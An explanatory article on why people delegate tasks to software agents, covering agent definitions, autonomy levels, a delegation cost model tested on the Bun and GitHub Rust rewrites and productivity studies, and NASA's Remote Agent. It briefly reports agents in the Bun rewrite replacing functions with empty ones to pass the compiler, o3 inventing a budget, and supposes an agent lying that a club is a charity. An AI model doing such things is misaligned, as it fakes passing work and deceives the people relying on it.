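# Which real-world tasks are handed to intelligent software agents, and why

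## What a software agent is and what it means to delegate a task to one

A software agent is a computer program that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own actions to pursue it, and carries them out in an environment such as a company's files, the web or a spacecraft. Delegating a task to an agent means giving it the task and the authority to decide how to do it. Many computer scientists began studying agents in the late 1980s, and many of the agents they built over the next decade worked from rules or from plans in formal logic. Most of today's agents are language-model agents, in which a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, makes the decisions.

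People delegate tasks to software agents for three reasons. Some work costs too much when people do it. Some requires a speed, a skill or a presence that people cannot supply, such as steering a spacecraft whose signals take many minutes to reach Earth. And some is so tedious that people would rather not do it, even though they could do it well.

### Observe, choose, act, observe again

An agent works in a loop. It observes its environment, chooses an action, carries it out, and observes what changed before choosing the next one. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) defines an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives.

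Each part of that definition rules something out. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, was not situated because it neither examined nor treated anyone. A user typed in the findings and got advice back. A thermostat is situated and acts without help, but Jennings and colleagues do not count it as an agent because it has one fixed response to one reading. A flexible system, in their sense, responds to changes in good time, takes the initiative toward its goal, and deals with people and other agents when the work requires it. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, had already used almost the same properties to define a "weak" notion of agency. The stronger notion, common in AI research, adds beliefs, intentions and other terms that normally describe people.

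The definition of an agent has never been sharp. Wooldridge and Jennings report the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question of what an agent is embarrasses agent researchers just as the question of what intelligence is embarrasses the rest of AI. Three decades later, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no standard answer. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and compare it with Anthropic's, which emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's wording closely resembles that of Etzioni and Weld (1995), who described an agent in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* as "someone who acts on your behalf". Nearly everyone agrees that an agent acts for somebody and chooses the steps.

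### One errand, three programs

Suppose the secretary of a chess club has to find and book a room for thirty people on a Thursday evening next month, for no more than £300.

A programmer could write an ordinary script for this. It would open the booking page of one known hall, fill in the date and the number of guests, submit the form and email the result to the secretary. If the hall is full, or its website has a new field, the script fails unless the programmer foresaw that case and wrote a branch for it. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, wanted to spare programmers from having to write these branches. Their softbot (the 1990s name for an agent that acts inside computers and networks) relied on a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions to get from the present state to a goal.

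A planning agent of that kind receives the errand as a logical statement that some room holds at least thirty people, costs at most £300 and is booked in the club's name for that evening. It also has a library of action descriptions. In the classic form, which Jennings and colleagues trace to a planner called STRIPS, each description lists the facts that must hold before the action, the facts it deletes and the facts it adds. "Reserve a room" requires that the room is free and that the agent has the hall's address. It deletes "the room is free" and adds "the room is booked". The planner then searches for a chain of actions that ends in the goal. If the agent lacks the hall's address, getting it becomes a subgoal, and the planner looks for an action that supplies it, perhaps a query to a directory. If the first hall is full, the planner backtracks and tries another. Since so much is unknown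 at the start, the agent has to alternate between planning and acting. When a vague request would take a lot of searching, Etzioni and Weld's design weighs that effort against the nuisance of asking the user a question.

Etzioni and Weld could support this approach with proofs that the planning algorithms of the day would find a plan if one existed, and that the plan would reach its goal as long as the planner's assumptions held. But somebody had to describe the relevant world in logic first. Such a planner can't use a hall manager's reply like "Thursday's tricky, but the upstairs room might do."

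Agents that researchers built for similar tasks had the same problem. Kautz, Selman and colleagues (1994), in *An Experiment in the Design of Software Agents*, describe a "visitorbot" that arranged meetings for guests at AT&T Bell Laboratories, a job they call routine but time-consuming for the host. Programs at the time could not read free text reliably, so people had to enter their preferred times on an email form, and small editing mistakes often made the form unreadable to the program. Everyone except the host complained that the system made life harder. Adding on-screen buttons prevented most of the errors. At Carnegie Mellon University, Zeng and Sycara (1995), in *Cooperative Intelligent Software Agents*, describe a more capable agent, Visitor Hoster, which searched staff databases for professors who shared a guest's interests, emailed the most senior ones, and drew up a timetable with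 a place for each meeting. It also depended on sources whose format its builders knew.

A language-model agent takes the secretary's request as an ordinary sentence. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into a model, which chooses what to do, and a harness, the surrounding software that carries out the choice and feeds the result back. For the chess club, the model might first propose a web search. The harness runs the search (one such action is called a tool call) and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model might then propose, in turn, opening a hall's page, writing to the manager and reading the reply. Nobody has to describe halls or bookings in logic, and the remark about the upstairs room is no longer an obstacle. However, there is no longer a proof that the model's proposals will achieve the goal, and the model can treat as fact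 something that nobody told it.

That happened in a real search for a venue in 2025. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four language-model agents tried to hold an event for 100 people in the San Francisco area. One of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a budget and based its search on it. In 26 days it sent only one email to a venue. Another agent started negotiating and learned that the price was $7,500, which the group did not have. None of the agents could make phone calls. Around the twentieth day, the people running the project told the agents to give up and choose a park, and 23 guests came. Those models are now well out of date. OpenClaw Manchester (2026), a meetup for users of the OpenClaw agent software, took place in a city-centre hotel on 1 April 2026, and its publicity named an agent called Gaskell as the sole organiser.

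### Automation, advice and delegation

The chess club's script automates a fixed procedure in which a person made every decision beforehand. A website that ranks halls by price gives advice, as MYCIN did, and the secretary decides and acts. When the secretary delegates the task, the secretary states the goal and the limits, and the agent both decides and acts. In 1995, Etzioni and Weld compared programs that help people on the internet to a backseat driver who constantly makes suggestions, a taxi driver who drops the passenger at an address and leaves, and a hotel concierge who makes the trip unnecessary. Delegation corresponds to the concierge, the only one of the three who would book the room for the secretary.

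The difference between advice and delegation matters most when the software makes a mistake. A person can reject bad advice before it does harm, but sees a bad delegated action only after the agent has taken it.

According to Etzioni and Weld, delegating a task also makes sense only if the goal is easier to state than the task is to do. A one-sentence request that saves an afternoon of emails easily meets this condition. Choosing a room for a wedding might not, because the couple may be unable to say what they want until they see it.

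People are also reluctant to give agents authority. Kautz and colleagues found that users generally objected to letting a program delete any of their incoming mail, so the researchers gave each agent its own mail address. The chess club must likewise choose between sharing its mailbox with its agent and giving the agent a separate one. If the hall requires a deposit, the club faces a harder choice about whether to let the agent spend its money.

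Xu and colleagues describe delegated work as a sequence in which the requester states the task, the agent acts, and someone or something checks the result. They write the check as *S* = *V*(*T*, *E*₀, *τ*, *E*, *O*), where *T* is the task with its constraints and permissions, *E*₀ and *E* are the state of the workspace before and after, *τ* is the record of the agent's actions and the feedback it received, and *O* is the outcome. The verdict *S* therefore depends on the record as well as the outcome. For example, an agent that gets a room for £250 can still fail the check if it got that price by telling the manager that the club was a charity.

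### How much autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps. The short history in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five levels, each named after the role left to the user. These five levels apply to the chess club as follows.

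| Level | The user's role | How the room gets booked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The secretary runs the search; the agent drafts an email when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the list of halls, and the secretary can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the search and asks which part of town the members prefer |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything but stops for permission before it pays a deposit |
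| 5 | Observer | The agent books the room; the secretary can watch, and reads the confirmation |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program whose only tool is a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day unsupervised. The secretary could keep the same agent and move it from level 4 to level 5 once a few bookings have gone well.

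Users need to know which level they are getting. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go. The researchers called this "prompt gambling".

### Dull, dirty and dangerous

An older formula in robotics is that machines should take over work that is dull, dirty or dangerous. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) examined 919 robotics publications from 1980 to 2024 that use the phrase. Only 25, or 2.7%, define any of the three words, and only 80 mention a specific job. The paper takes its own definitions from social science. Dangerous work causes injury or carries a risk of harm. Dirty work has a physical, social or moral taint, so it includes debt collection as well as refuse collection. Dull work is repetitive and leaves the worker little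 freedom.

Dull work in the robotics formula corresponds roughly to tedious work in the case for software agents. Dangerous work overlaps with demand where the danger keeps people out altogether, as in deep space. Where people can do a dangerous job but get hurt doing it, the danger is a reason to delegate that cost, demand and tedium don't cover. Dirt hardly matters to a program that handles files, but content moderation is a digital form of morally tainted work, and Nakajima and colleagues list it among the jobs that technology companies keep out of their customers' sight. The three D's leave out cost, but some longer versions of the formula add "dear", and "demanding" too.

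The same review gives a reason to be careful with the argument from tedium. In the studies that Nakajima and colleagues cite, refuse collectors name the variety of the tasks as one of the job's chief attractions. An outsider would call the job dull based on figures from the United States, where 57% of collectors say that they make repetitive motions continually and only 39% say that they are free to set their own tasks, priorities or goals. A manager who delegates other people's work to an agent would therefore have to ask them whether it is tedious, whereas the chess club's secretary knows at first hand whether booking rooms is.

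### What the surveys of the 1990s listed

Researchers had a wide range of work in mind for agents from early on. In 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings cited projects in power network management, air-traffic control, particle accelerators, telecommunications, patient care, spacecraft control, document retrieval, transport, factory scheduling and steel-coil processing. They also imagined a digital assistant that, when a conference accepts its user's paper, looks up the cheapest way to travel there without being asked, a task similar to the chess club's errand. They did not promise that such an assistant would be available soon.

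In 1998 Jennings and colleagues reported that some agent systems were running outside the laboratory. One, built on a software platform called ARCHON, helped manage electricity transport in northern Spain. Another, OASIS, was on trial at Sydney airport, where it created an agent for each aircraft entering the airspace and gave it the aircraft's goals, such as landing on a certain runway at a certain time. They also listed electronic commerce and business process management as application areas. In 1999 NASA's Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 probe.

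Much of this work is demanding, since a power grid or a busy airspace can change faster than a person can follow. Document retrieval is more tedious than demanding. Programming appears in neither survey's list of applications, but it is the first example Xu and colleagues give of the complex work people now delegate.

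## When delegating a task pays: the arithmetic, tested on programming

Delegating a task saves the work of doing it, but someone still has to explain the task, pay for the agent, check the result, redo the work if the agent fails, and bear the harm from any undetected mistakes. Delegation is worthwhile when all of this is less of a burden than doing the task by hand.

Write *H* for the cost of a person's time on the task. The cost of delegating it, *D*, is then

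*D* = *S* + *A* + *V* + *qH* + *pL*

Here *S* is the cost of specifying the task, *A* the cost of running the agent, and *V* the cost of verifying its work. All three are amounts of money, unlike the *S* and *V* in the formula by Xu and colleagues. The check finds a failure with probability *q*, and a person then does the whole task at cost *H*. An error gets past the check with probability *p* and does harm *L*. Delegation pays when *D* is less than *H*.

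### An example with imaginary numbers

Suppose a small online shop needs to fix a bug in its checkout page. A programmer whose time costs $80 an hour would take four hours, so *H* is $320. Describing the bug to an agent takes the programmer 15 minutes ($20), the agent costs $5, and checking the fix takes 45 minutes ($60). One attempt in five fails the check (*q* = 0.2), and one in a hundred contains an error that nobody notices (*p* = 0.01).

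| Cost | Unnoticed error costs $2,000 | Unnoticed error costs $50,000 | Same $50,000, stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying, *S* | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Running the agent, *A* | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Checking, *V* | $60 | $60 | $160 |
| Redoing failures, *qH* | $64 | $64 | $67 |
| Unnoticed errors, *pL* | $20 | $500 | $50 |
| Total, *D* | $169 | $649 | $302 |

If the worst outcome is a day when discount codes don't work, which would cost the shop $2,000, delegation costs $169 and saves $151 compared with the programmer's $320. If an error would charge thousands of customers twice and cost $50,000, delegation costs $649, about twice as much as the programmer. The agent is equally good in both cases, and only the size of the possible loss differs. The first four costs come to $149, so delegation and the programmer cost the same when the possible loss is ($320 − $149) / 0.01 = $17,100.

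In the last column, the shop spends another $100 on checking and catches 90% of the errors that used to get through. That lowers *p* to 0.001 and raises *q* slightly, to 0.209, because someone has to redo the work containing the newly caught errors. Delegation pays again, but only by $18, and checking makes up more than half the cost.

The model assumes the programmer makes no errors, which overstates how reliable people are. If the programmer were just as likely as the agent to let through a $50,000 error, that risk would add $500 to *H*, making it $820. Delegating would then cost $749, which is less than doing the work by hand. The model also uses average costs, but a shop that would go bankrupt after a single $50,000 loss shouldn't accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of it just because delegating is cheaper on average. *p* is the hardest of these numbers to estimate because it counts errors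 that nobody noticed.

### Where cost, demand and tedium enter

With the shop's figures and a possible loss of $2,000, delegation pays when *H*, the cost of doing the job by hand, is more than about $131, or a little over an hour and a half of the programmer's time. For shorter jobs, explaining the task and checking the result use up too much of the savings. Etzioni and Weld's condition from the 1990s was that the goal should be easier to state than the task is to do. Under this model, the result should also be easier to check than to produce.

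The formula has to change for demand. A controller on Earth can't react within seconds to a fault on a distant spacecraft at any wage, so *H* is in effect infinite, and a person can't redo what the agent gets wrong. The agent's costs should instead be compared with *B*, the benefit of having the task done at all. A failure then means losing *B*, and delegation pays when *S* + *A* + *V* + *pL* is less than (1 − *q*)*B*. The same formula applies to work that people could do but would leave undone because *H* is greater than *B*.

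Wages don't reflect how much a worker dislikes a tedious job. Suppose a job takes an hour and a half and costs the shop $120 in wages, while delegating it costs $129. Counting only those costs, the programmer should do it. But if the programmer would give up $30 to avoid the job, its full cost is $150, while the cost of delegating rises only to $135, because the programmer might still have to do the tedious job. An employer may notice that extra $30 only when the job stays on a list for months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how Asana and Airbnb used AI to move their old software tests to new tools, a boring, low-priority job that they had long put off.

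Checking can be tedious too, in which case delegation replaces one dull task with another, and a bored checker misses more.

### Two large rewrites

Programming is a good test of the model because researchers and companies have measured both what agents save there and what they cost. The most detailed accounts concern rewrites, in which a team translates a working program into another programming language. Programmers long regarded rewrites as a mistake because they take months or years and leave users with roughly the same program.

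Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents running on Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

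On those figures, the agents were cheaper if an engineer costs more than $55,000 a year, far less than experienced engineers at American software companies earn. Sumner's own time adds to the agents' cost, but it was mostly a matter of days. Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025, so the estimate comes from an employee of the company that sells the model.

Sumner's account also illustrates the model's other terms. Specifying the task took about three hours of discussion with Claude, which produced a guide to translating Zig into Rust. Agents then wrote a second document on how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and Sumner tried the whole process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and few people could have written the same instructions in three hours.

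Bun already had a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the software and compare what it does with what it should do. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without changes. On one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million comparisons. Two more agents reviewed each piece of translated code. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days and read a lot of the code, but nobody could have read all of the million lines the agents added.

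The agents often failed. At one point, up to 64 of them at a time were undoing one another's work because they shared the same files. When Sumner told them to get the code through the Rust compiler, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. Each time, Sumner changed the instructions and let the agents try again. The term *qH* assumes that a person redoes the failed work. If an agent can try again and a test can show whether it has succeeded, a failure requires little more than another run.

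Some errors got past the checks. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the rewrite but not after it, all since fixed. One came from a command that looks almost the same in the two languages. Zig always runs the instruction inside it, but Rust's compiler drops the whole line from the version that users would get, so a feature for web developers worked in the test version and broke in that one. Sumner had limited the harm from such errors by merging the new code weeks before putting it into a numbered release.

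The saving of three engineer-years is partly hypothetical. Sumner writes of a rewrite by hand that "We never would've done that," because Bun could not go a year without bug fixes or new features. The proper comparison is therefore with *B*. For $165,000, Bun got a version that fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster on Sumner's benchmarks. In one test that used to leak memory, the new version needed 609 megabytes, compared with 6,745 for the old one.

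GitHub's rewrite went more slowly, taking about 14 and a half weeks to move the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". According to Engineer's Codex, Toub said it took about $120,000 in AI usage and three weeks of Toub's own time, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases along the way.

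GitHub's announcement credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true in a narrow sense. Toub drove the project, but teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the new software to other programs. Even with their help, Jovanović points out, no human read all 800,000 lines. The $120,000 and three weeks leave out the teammates' time, so the best-known figure omits part of *V*.

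Both projects were rewrites, which suit agents, according to Engineer's Codex, because the old program serves as the specification, making *S* small, and because anyone can compare the new program's behavior with the old one's, making *V* small. A new product has no old program to copy. Even a rewrite has requirements that nobody wrote down. When Downie moved a blogging program of about 40,000 lines to a newer framework, before agents could help, old web addresses still had to work and users had to be able to log in with their existing passwords (*Making the migration affordable*, 2026). Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss hidden behavior of this kind. Companies write long blog posts about rewrites that succeed, so these two are weak evidence of how often such projects fail.

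### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary programming work than success stories do. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. Output was counted in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that colleagues review before merging them into the main version.

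The average active developer's monthly output slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But the doubling took ten months, and the order itself had little visible effect.

To find out how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer began using AI tools. Colleagues who were not using AI in the same month showed what else was changing at the company. In simplified form, their more cautious model is

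log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + β₁ × (uses AI) + β₂ × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

The β₁ term captures an immediate jump of about 12%, and the β₂ term captures a gain that grows with use. At the level of use in April 2026, they add up to 0.38 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.46. The rest of the doubling reached everyone at once in early 2026. AI may have caused it, for instance through better models that everybody had, but the data can't show whether it did. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect at a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.09.

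When a company sets a numerical target, employees may find ways to hit it without doing more work. The most obvious way here would be to split each change into several small ones, and the growth of the median pull request from 35 lines to 61 is evidence against that. Developers worked about one more day a month, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request. Each pull request that would not have existed without AI cost roughly $37 if AI caused the whole increase, and $61 if it caused only the 1.46-fold part. Both amounts are less than the imaginary shop pays its programmer for an hour, so *A* was small for this company even after rising twentyfold.

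The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing, although productive people may simply use the tools more. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. He and colleagues see a parallel with an earlier field study in which experienced open-source developers, working on mature projects, were 19% slower with AI. Under the model, a possible reason is that an expert who knows an old program well can change it quickly, so *H* is low, while explaining its peculiarities to an agent and checking the result takes longer than usual.

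These results are probably at the upper end of what companies could expect at the time, because this company paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new projects. The models have improved since April 2026.

### From written code to finished software

Pull requests are still only proposed changes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) asked in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* how much of the extra code ends up in software that people can install. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where many programmers store their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before the tools were so common, and measured the change at each stage of production. The tools ranged from automatic completion to agents that work on their own.

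| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer who wrote 17 times as much code released 30% more software. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, since an agent can write many lines where a person would write few. But even the 2.8-fold increase in commits had mostly disappeared by the release stage. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, however, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software by themselves.

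Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate how easily AI output can replace that work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The higher the value, the more easily one input can make up for less of the other. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless. Their estimate is 0.25, so extra AI output makes up for little of the missing human work.

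A small calculation shows what that implies. In the standard formula, output *Y* depends on the AI's contribution *X* and on human effort *E*:

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*E*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, while the equal weights of one half are an assumption for this example. *X* and *E* both start at 1, so *Y* is also 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and making it infinite raises output by 26%. Most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling. After that, output can rise much further only with more human effort or less need for it.

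Demirer and colleagues found that new apps became more numerous overall across four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but people did not use new apps any more than before, and a growing share of them found hardly any users. The study does not establish whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits might be larger. In the model, when the cost of delegating falls, tasks with a smaller benefit *B* become worth doing. These include fixing bugs that users have complained about for years, as well as building apps that turn out to have no users.

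### Work without a test suite

Much professional work has no equivalent of Bun's test suite. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried giving agents some of its own work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a trial in which a staff member chose three tasks that people there had done, because standard benchmarks all seemed to have the same limitations. Evaluating such work is subjective, so a person has to judge the result.

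The model assumes that a person throws away a failed attempt and starts again, which is too harsh when the attempt can be repaired. Suppose an agent writes research reports for a company, and every one falls short of the standard the company expects of its employees. The model would set *q* equal to 1, and delegation could never be worthwhile. But a report that is most of the way to the standard may need only an hour of repairs, though an expert would also have to read the whole report carefully to find what needs repair.

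Leaving the judgment to the agent is risky, because an agent may approve its own report when a human expert would not. Sumner's reviewing agents had less opportunity to make this mistake, since they worked separately from the agents that wrote the code, and the final check was a test suite.

### Why checking becomes the main cost

In the online shop example, the programmer takes four hours to fix the bug by hand, and a colleague might spend another 45 minutes reviewing the fix, which is 16% of the human time. When an agent writes the fix, the review still takes 45 minutes, but it makes up 75% of the human time because the only other human work is fifteen minutes of writing instructions. A further fall in the price of AI would save little, because even a free agent would lower the total cost only from $169 to $164.

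When agents make changes easier to produce, reviewers also have more to check. A reviewer who needs 45 minutes for each change can review ten in an eight-hour day, however many the agents produce. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but the time spent reviewing each one rose by 91%, and the teams completed only 21% more tasks.

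At the company that doubled its output, the number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Because the total had tripled, these figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review.

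The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many without commenting. Some of those approvals surely followed a careful reading, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that a growing load can tire reviewers until they skim or skip the work. A company may then believe it is still spending *V* on review when it is accepting a higher *p*, and its count of merged changes will not reveal the difference.

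So far the damage is hard to find. He and colleagues report that the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence about slow damage. Reviewing code also teaches programmers what their colleagues have built, so if nobody reads the code, the next serious fault may take much longer to repair. The study's quality measures would not capture that delay.

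There are several ways to reduce the work of checking. A test takes almost no effort to rerun, but someone has to write it, and it catches only the kinds of error its author thought of. AI reviewers are cheap and don't get tired, but they may miss the same errors as the agent whose work they check. A company can also limit the harm from errors instead of looking harder for them, as Bun did by merging its new code weeks before a release and GitHub did by replacing one component at a time.

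Some programmers want to drop human review altogether, and the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code. Others insist that a person should always decide what to merge. Under the cost model used here, the choice depends on *L*, the cost of a mistake. If the shop skips the check, the 20% of attempts that would have failed it go through, along with the 1% that the check would have missed. Delegating then costs $25 plus 0.21 × *L*, against $149 plus 0.01 × *L* with the check. The two are equal when *L* is $620. On these numbers, the shop should let the agent's work through unchecked if a mistake would cost less than $620, and pay for the 45-minute check if it would cost between $620 and $17,100. Above that, the shop needs a stricter check or should give the task to the programmer. One recommendation is that companies make a similar decision in advance,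 by settling which changes may go in without human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

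## Spacecraft control: why NASA let software command Deep Space 1

In 1999 NASA let a software agent command Deep Space 1, even though spacecraft operators often can't take back a botched task from an agent as a programmer can. The spacecraft may be out of contact, or it may be too late to act.

Deep Space 1 left Earth on 24 October 1998 to test risky new technologies that future missions would need (Rayman, Varghese and colleagues, 1999, *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission*). One of the twelve technologies on board was Remote Agent, software that takes goals from people on Earth, plans how to reach them, carries out the plan and deals with some of the faults it meets. NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), both in California, developed it together. Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for 35 hours in all.

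### How people run a spacecraft

Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, describe the usual routine. Planners and scientists first settle which observations the spacecraft will make and when. Specialists turn this plan into a sequence, a list of dozens or hundreds of commands, each with the time it must run. A command may open a valve or turn the main antenna toward Earth. The team must make sure the sequence breaks no known constraints, such as a rule against taking pictures while the engine is firing. It often also simulates the sequence and revises it if the predicted behavior is unacceptable.

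The Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of large antennas, sends the finished sequence during a booked session. A program on the spacecraft then issues each command at its scheduled time, while engineers on Earth compare the returning measurements with their predictions. Between sessions the spacecraft can broadcast at a low data rate, but no one on Earth is guaranteed to be listening, so it generally can't get help quickly.

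A fixed sequence of commands cannot adapt when a part breaks. Separate fault-protection software handles some failures completely, but for others it aborts the sequence and puts the spacecraft into a safe mode, which uses a minimum of equipment. Safe mode can last for days or weeks while people work out what happened, and the spacecraft misses any observations planned for that time.

Deep Space 1 had such a fault on 6 May 1999, while operators were sending it the files for Remote Agent. According to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999), the team had the spacecraft cruising normally again by early the next afternoon. But the shutdown had deleted a software change that the agent needed, so the team had to send and install it again.

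### Four reasons to move the work on board

The first reason was the cost of operators. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) reports that traditional missions such as Galileo to Jupiter and Cassini to Saturn cost more than a billion dollars each and needed 100 to 300 people on the ground throughout. Routine flying needs fewer people, but most of the effort goes into being ready for extraordinary situations. NASA wanted new missions that cost less than $100 million, took two or three years to develop and needed only a small team. Assuming an operator costs $150,000 a year, a crew of 200 would cost $30 million a year and use up a $100 million budget in a little over three years.

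Simply hiring fewer people causes other problems. NASA's Sojourner rover had a small ground crew during its two months on Mars in 1997, and Muscettola and colleagues report that tired operators made commanding errors and missed chances to do science. Deep Space 1's ground crew later had to take over work that software had been doing. A program called AutoNav, separate from Remote Agent, had been steering the ion engine, a weak but very efficient engine that runs for weeks at a time, until an instrument for tracking stars failed. Marc Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, said in Nextgov's *All systems go for NASA tech* (2002) that controlling the engine from the ground "involved much more intensive work on our part".

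Time on the Deep Space Network was also scarce. Rayman explained in the mission log that NASA wanted to launch many more spacecraft without spending more money, so the network would have to devote less time to each. A spacecraft that makes its own plans needs to communicate with Earth less often. NASA could have built more antennas instead, so this reason is also about cost.

No amount of money can shorten the signal delay. On 17 May 1999 Deep Space 1 was 120 million kilometers away, and a radio signal took more than 13 minutes to get there and back. At Saturn the round trip takes more than two hours. But the delay matters only when events unfold in less time than the round trip takes. Full recovery from the fault of 6 May took about a week, and nearly all of that time went into human work, since each exchange with the spacecraft took only 13 minutes.

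Spacecraft must handle some faults without waiting for Earth. To enter orbit around Saturn, Cassini had to fire its main engine within a fixed period, and Saturn would block its contact with Earth, so nobody could help if the engine shut down. Cassini's designers therefore wrote special software to switch to the backup engine, restart the same sequence and recalculate how much the spacecraft still had to change its speed. Pell and colleagues call this just enough autonomy for one problem. The software couldn't produce a new sequence, so it was no use in any other phase of the flight.

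An agent can thus save money on operators and antenna time, and it can act when signal delay or an urgent fault prevents people on Earth from doing so. Cassini shows, however, that engineers can write a fixed program for an emergency they foresee, so an agent is one of two ways to get the same protection. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues write in *Remote Agent Experiment*, the project's final report, that missions gave such thorough protection only to critical maneuvers because the analysis was expensive. An agent that could work out its own response might extend that protection to the rest of the flight for less money, and might also cope with combinations of faults that nobody had listed in advance.

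NASA tried the agent on Deep Space 1 while the spacecraft was cruising between planets, when people could have done all of the work. The flight was therefore most relevant to the argument that using an agent saves money.

### Planner, executive and Livingstone

In 1995, JPL engineers challenged a group of AI researchers to build an agent for spacecraft within five months. That autumn, their prototype flew a simulated spacecraft into orbit around Saturn. It made new plans after many kinds of failure, including some caused by mistakes in the simulator. This success won Remote Agent its place on Deep Space 1.

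In ordinary flight software, programmers write instructions for what the spacecraft should do in each situation. Remote Agent instead combined general reasoning programs with a model, or description, of the particular spacecraft. In principle, another mission could reuse the reasoning programs with a new model. The agent had three main parts.

**The planner and scheduler** turned goals into activities while keeping track of time and electrical power. It gave each part of the spacecraft a timeline and filled the timelines with activities and conditions, each with a beginning and an end. Rules in its model specified how these had to fit together. For example, a period of ion thrust required 2,416 watts, the engine had to be on standby immediately before and after it, and the spacecraft had to point in one direction throughout. Starting from the goals and the spacecraft's present state, the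 planner added whatever the rules required and backtracked when two requirements conflicted.

The plans for the flight contained 15 to 25 activities and 90 to 134 constraints. Each took 50 to 90 minutes to produce, using about a quarter of the flight computer's capacity. Bernard and colleagues concede that the planner was too slow for situations that need a response within seconds or a few minutes, so faster parts of the agent had to handle those.

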